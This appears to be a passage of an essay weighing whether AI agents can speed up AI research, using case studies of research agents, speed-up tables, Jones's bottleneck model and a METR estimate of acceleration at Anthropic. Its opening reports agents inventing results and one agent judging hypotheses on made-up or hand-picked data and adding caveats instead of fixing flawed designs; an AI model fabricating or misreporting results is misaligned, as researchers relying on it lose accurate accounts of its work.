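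These are failures of rigour, so they are weak evidence about the quality of the ideas. A brilliant idea tested in only one small experiment would have failed the same inspection. The large differences between agents also suggest that developers can fix some of these faults, but others may be harder to remove. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) examined 800 research runs and found the same core failures in all eight systems it tested, although some systems invented results far more often than others.

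*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports two case studies that come closest to testing premise 3 directly. In each, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to answer the central question of an unpublished paper. One paper was about personas and the other was about TabPFN, a neural network for data in tables. The agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and separate GPU time for each question. The researchers who had spent months on the original papers then reviewed the agent's work.

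The agent did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent proposed directions much like those of the original researchers, but then rejected its own hypotheses based on small datasets it had made up or picked by hand. It gave up its most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. When automated reviewers pointed out flaws in the design, it added caveats instead of redesigning the study. It finished with over half of the $3,000 unspent. A repeat of one study with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in nearly all the same ways.

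ScientistTwo also ran partly on Opus 4.8. The same model helped beat most of the published results it faced when people supplied a dataset and a score, but failed both times it had to decide what would answer a question. The comparison is imperfect because ScientistTwo surrounds the model with far more elaborate software and starts from working code. It is still good evidence that systems that cannot do normal research often succeed at engineering and improving a score. Such successes therefore have a likelihood ratio close to 1, as premise 3 implies.

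The two failures are weaker evidence that the model is incapable of insight. People get papers accepted at ICLR only 32% of the time, and a capable system with the same acceptance rate would fail twice in a row 46% of the time. Even if an incapable system always failed, two failures would lower an observer's estimate of the chance that the system is capable only from 20% to about 10%. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and the models are older than the best models of December 2026.

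Reviewers gave one of the papers 3 out of 4 for originality, its highest mark. The agent's main weakness was judging whether its evidence was good enough and when to start again. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes similar problems in two working systems, whose agents got stuck in one direction of search or fixated on a metric. Its remedy was to have another agent reframe the problem when progress stalled. If such remedies work, models may get better at normal research without getting better at having ideas.

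### Faster progress without machine insight

Even a model that never has an insight can save researchers a lot of time. Suppose researchers spend 5% of their time on insight and 95% on incremental work. If models did the incremental work instantly, a project that took 100 days would take five, so research would be 20 times as fast, even if insight produced 90% of the value.

| Share of time spent on insight | Speed-up if incremental work is 10 times as fast | Speed-up if it takes no time |
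|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.9 times | 20 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 1.2 times | 1.25 times |

No one knows what share of researchers' working time insight takes. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers and found that planning the direction of research took them relatively little time but was crucial to a project's productivity. Some described their work in ways that suggested coding agents could take over half of their hours. This is consistent with insight taking a small share of working time, but eight interviews are too few to distinguish 5% from 20%.

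The most serious objection is that a survey of researchers' working hours would miss the time spent waiting for an idea. Three years may pass before someone sees that a method is worth trying, and because researchers in the field are busy with other things in the meantime, the survey would count those years as incremental work. If 60% of the time between major advances is spent waiting, and faster incremental work does not shorten the wait, progress can speed up by a factor of at most about 1.7.

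Sceptics have to defend both parts of that assumption. Researchers often get ideas from surprising results, and faster experiments produce surprises sooner. Researchers also have more time to think if models take over their programming. But an idea that depends on one person's chance encounter with another field may not come any sooner.

### Computing power and misleading trials

In an online debate in early 2025, a sceptic raised two further objections. He argued that AI companies already use all their computing power for experiments, so faster engineers would mostly wait for results. He also thought that progress depends on senior researchers' decisions about which ideas to back, and that these decisions need large experiments. If a shortage of engineering were the bottleneck, he argued, rich companies would already have hired enough engineers to remove it.

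His opponent replied that engineering is most of the labour and that companies compete for good engineers about as hard as they do for researchers. Engineers also make experiments cheaper. He estimated that 50 copies of a 2024 model, each working a quarter of the time, would cost about $400,000 a year, while 2,000 GPUs for one researcher would cost about $35 million. The agents would therefore take little computing power away from experiments. But the same figures also support the sceptic's case, because they suggest that experiments, which AI cannot simply replace, are by far the largest cost.

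Suppose, for example, that insight takes 5% of research time, engineering 45% and waiting for experiments 50%. Instant engineering would make research only 1.8 times as fast. If models also found ways to halve the computation each experiment needs, research would be 3.3 times as fast. AI's ability to make experiments more efficient may therefore matter more than its coding speed.

The sceptic also objected that small trials mislead, because methods that work in small models may fail in large ones, and vice versa. Running ten times as many small experiments would then help little. A third participant cited studies in which newer methods beat older ones at both small and large scales. The sceptic then refined his claim, saying that some methods gain far more from scale than others and a few cannot work at all in a weak model. RLVR, for instance, achieves little if the model never finds a correct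 answer.

The LSTM experiments support the refined claim better than the original one, since someone who ran only the smallest comparisons would still have picked the transformer. But no number of small trials would reveal a method's advantage if it appears only above a certain scale.

### When money can move to the bottleneck

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, offers a more general way to calculate these limits. (He is not the Jones who compared ideas to recipes.) He treats research as a set of tasks and makes the speed of progress depend on a kind of average of what researchers achieve at each:

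progress ∝ [average of r(j)^θ]^(1/θ), with θ below 0.

Here r(j) is the output at task j, and θ sets how strongly a weak task limits overall progress. As θ falls towards minus infinity, progress comes to depend entirely on the weakest task. At θ = −1 the formula is the harmonic mean, the average used in Amdahl's law.

Suppose AI becomes unlimited at some tasks, and that the tasks it cannot improve took a share u of the original spending. Jones's results then imply that

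greatest speed-up = (1/u)^(1 − 1/θ).

| Share of spending on tasks AI cannot improve | Weakest task decides (θ → −∞) | Harmonic mean (θ = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 times | 400 times |
| 35% | 2.9 times | 8.2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 80% | 1.25 times | 1.6 times |

The 400 is surprising, since Amdahl's law gives only 20 for the same 5%. They differ because once AI does 95% of the work almost for free, a company can spend its whole budget on the remaining 5%, which then gets 20 times as much money as before. The company gains a factor of 20 from the work AI has taken over and another factor of 20 from the extra people it puts on the bottleneck.

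This second gain is doubtful if the bottleneck is insight. Twenty times the salary budget pays for 20 times as many researchers, but they may not have 20 times as many insights, especially if some people are persistently much more likely to have them. The second row is also more realistic if experiments are another 30% of spending that AI cannot reduce.

Jones reports estimates of θ for hundreds of scientific and technical fields. All are below zero, with a median of about −1. The estimates come from differences between people working together, so they may not apply to AI. He also thinks bottlenecks are strong because his computer does calculations in a minute that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. In his model with θ = −1, AI would have to take over about half of the research tasks people now do before progress could become ten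 times as fast, no matter how good it was at them.

### What has happened at Anthropic

The best measurement of an actual speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimate that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

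The figure is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

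METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before, and AI raised that to 2 times. By Amdahl's law, AI must then have removed at least 40% of the time the work would otherwise have taken. This counts against the conclusion that automating incremental work will not speed progress much, unless Anthropic's models have been producing major insights that the company keeps secret.

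Sceptics can reply that the measurement covers only the kind of progress they never doubted. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how well the result applies to messier work. If the next stage needs a new method, a company could improve its scores twice as fast and still be no closer to finding one. METR's own August study of public records had found no clear acceleration, though companies may not disclose their best improvements.

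The sceptic in the 2025 debate had guessed that AI short of AGI might at most double the pace of AI research. METR's estimate is close to that limit, and Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. If the pace rises well above double while people still supply the main ideas, the sceptic's limit was too low.
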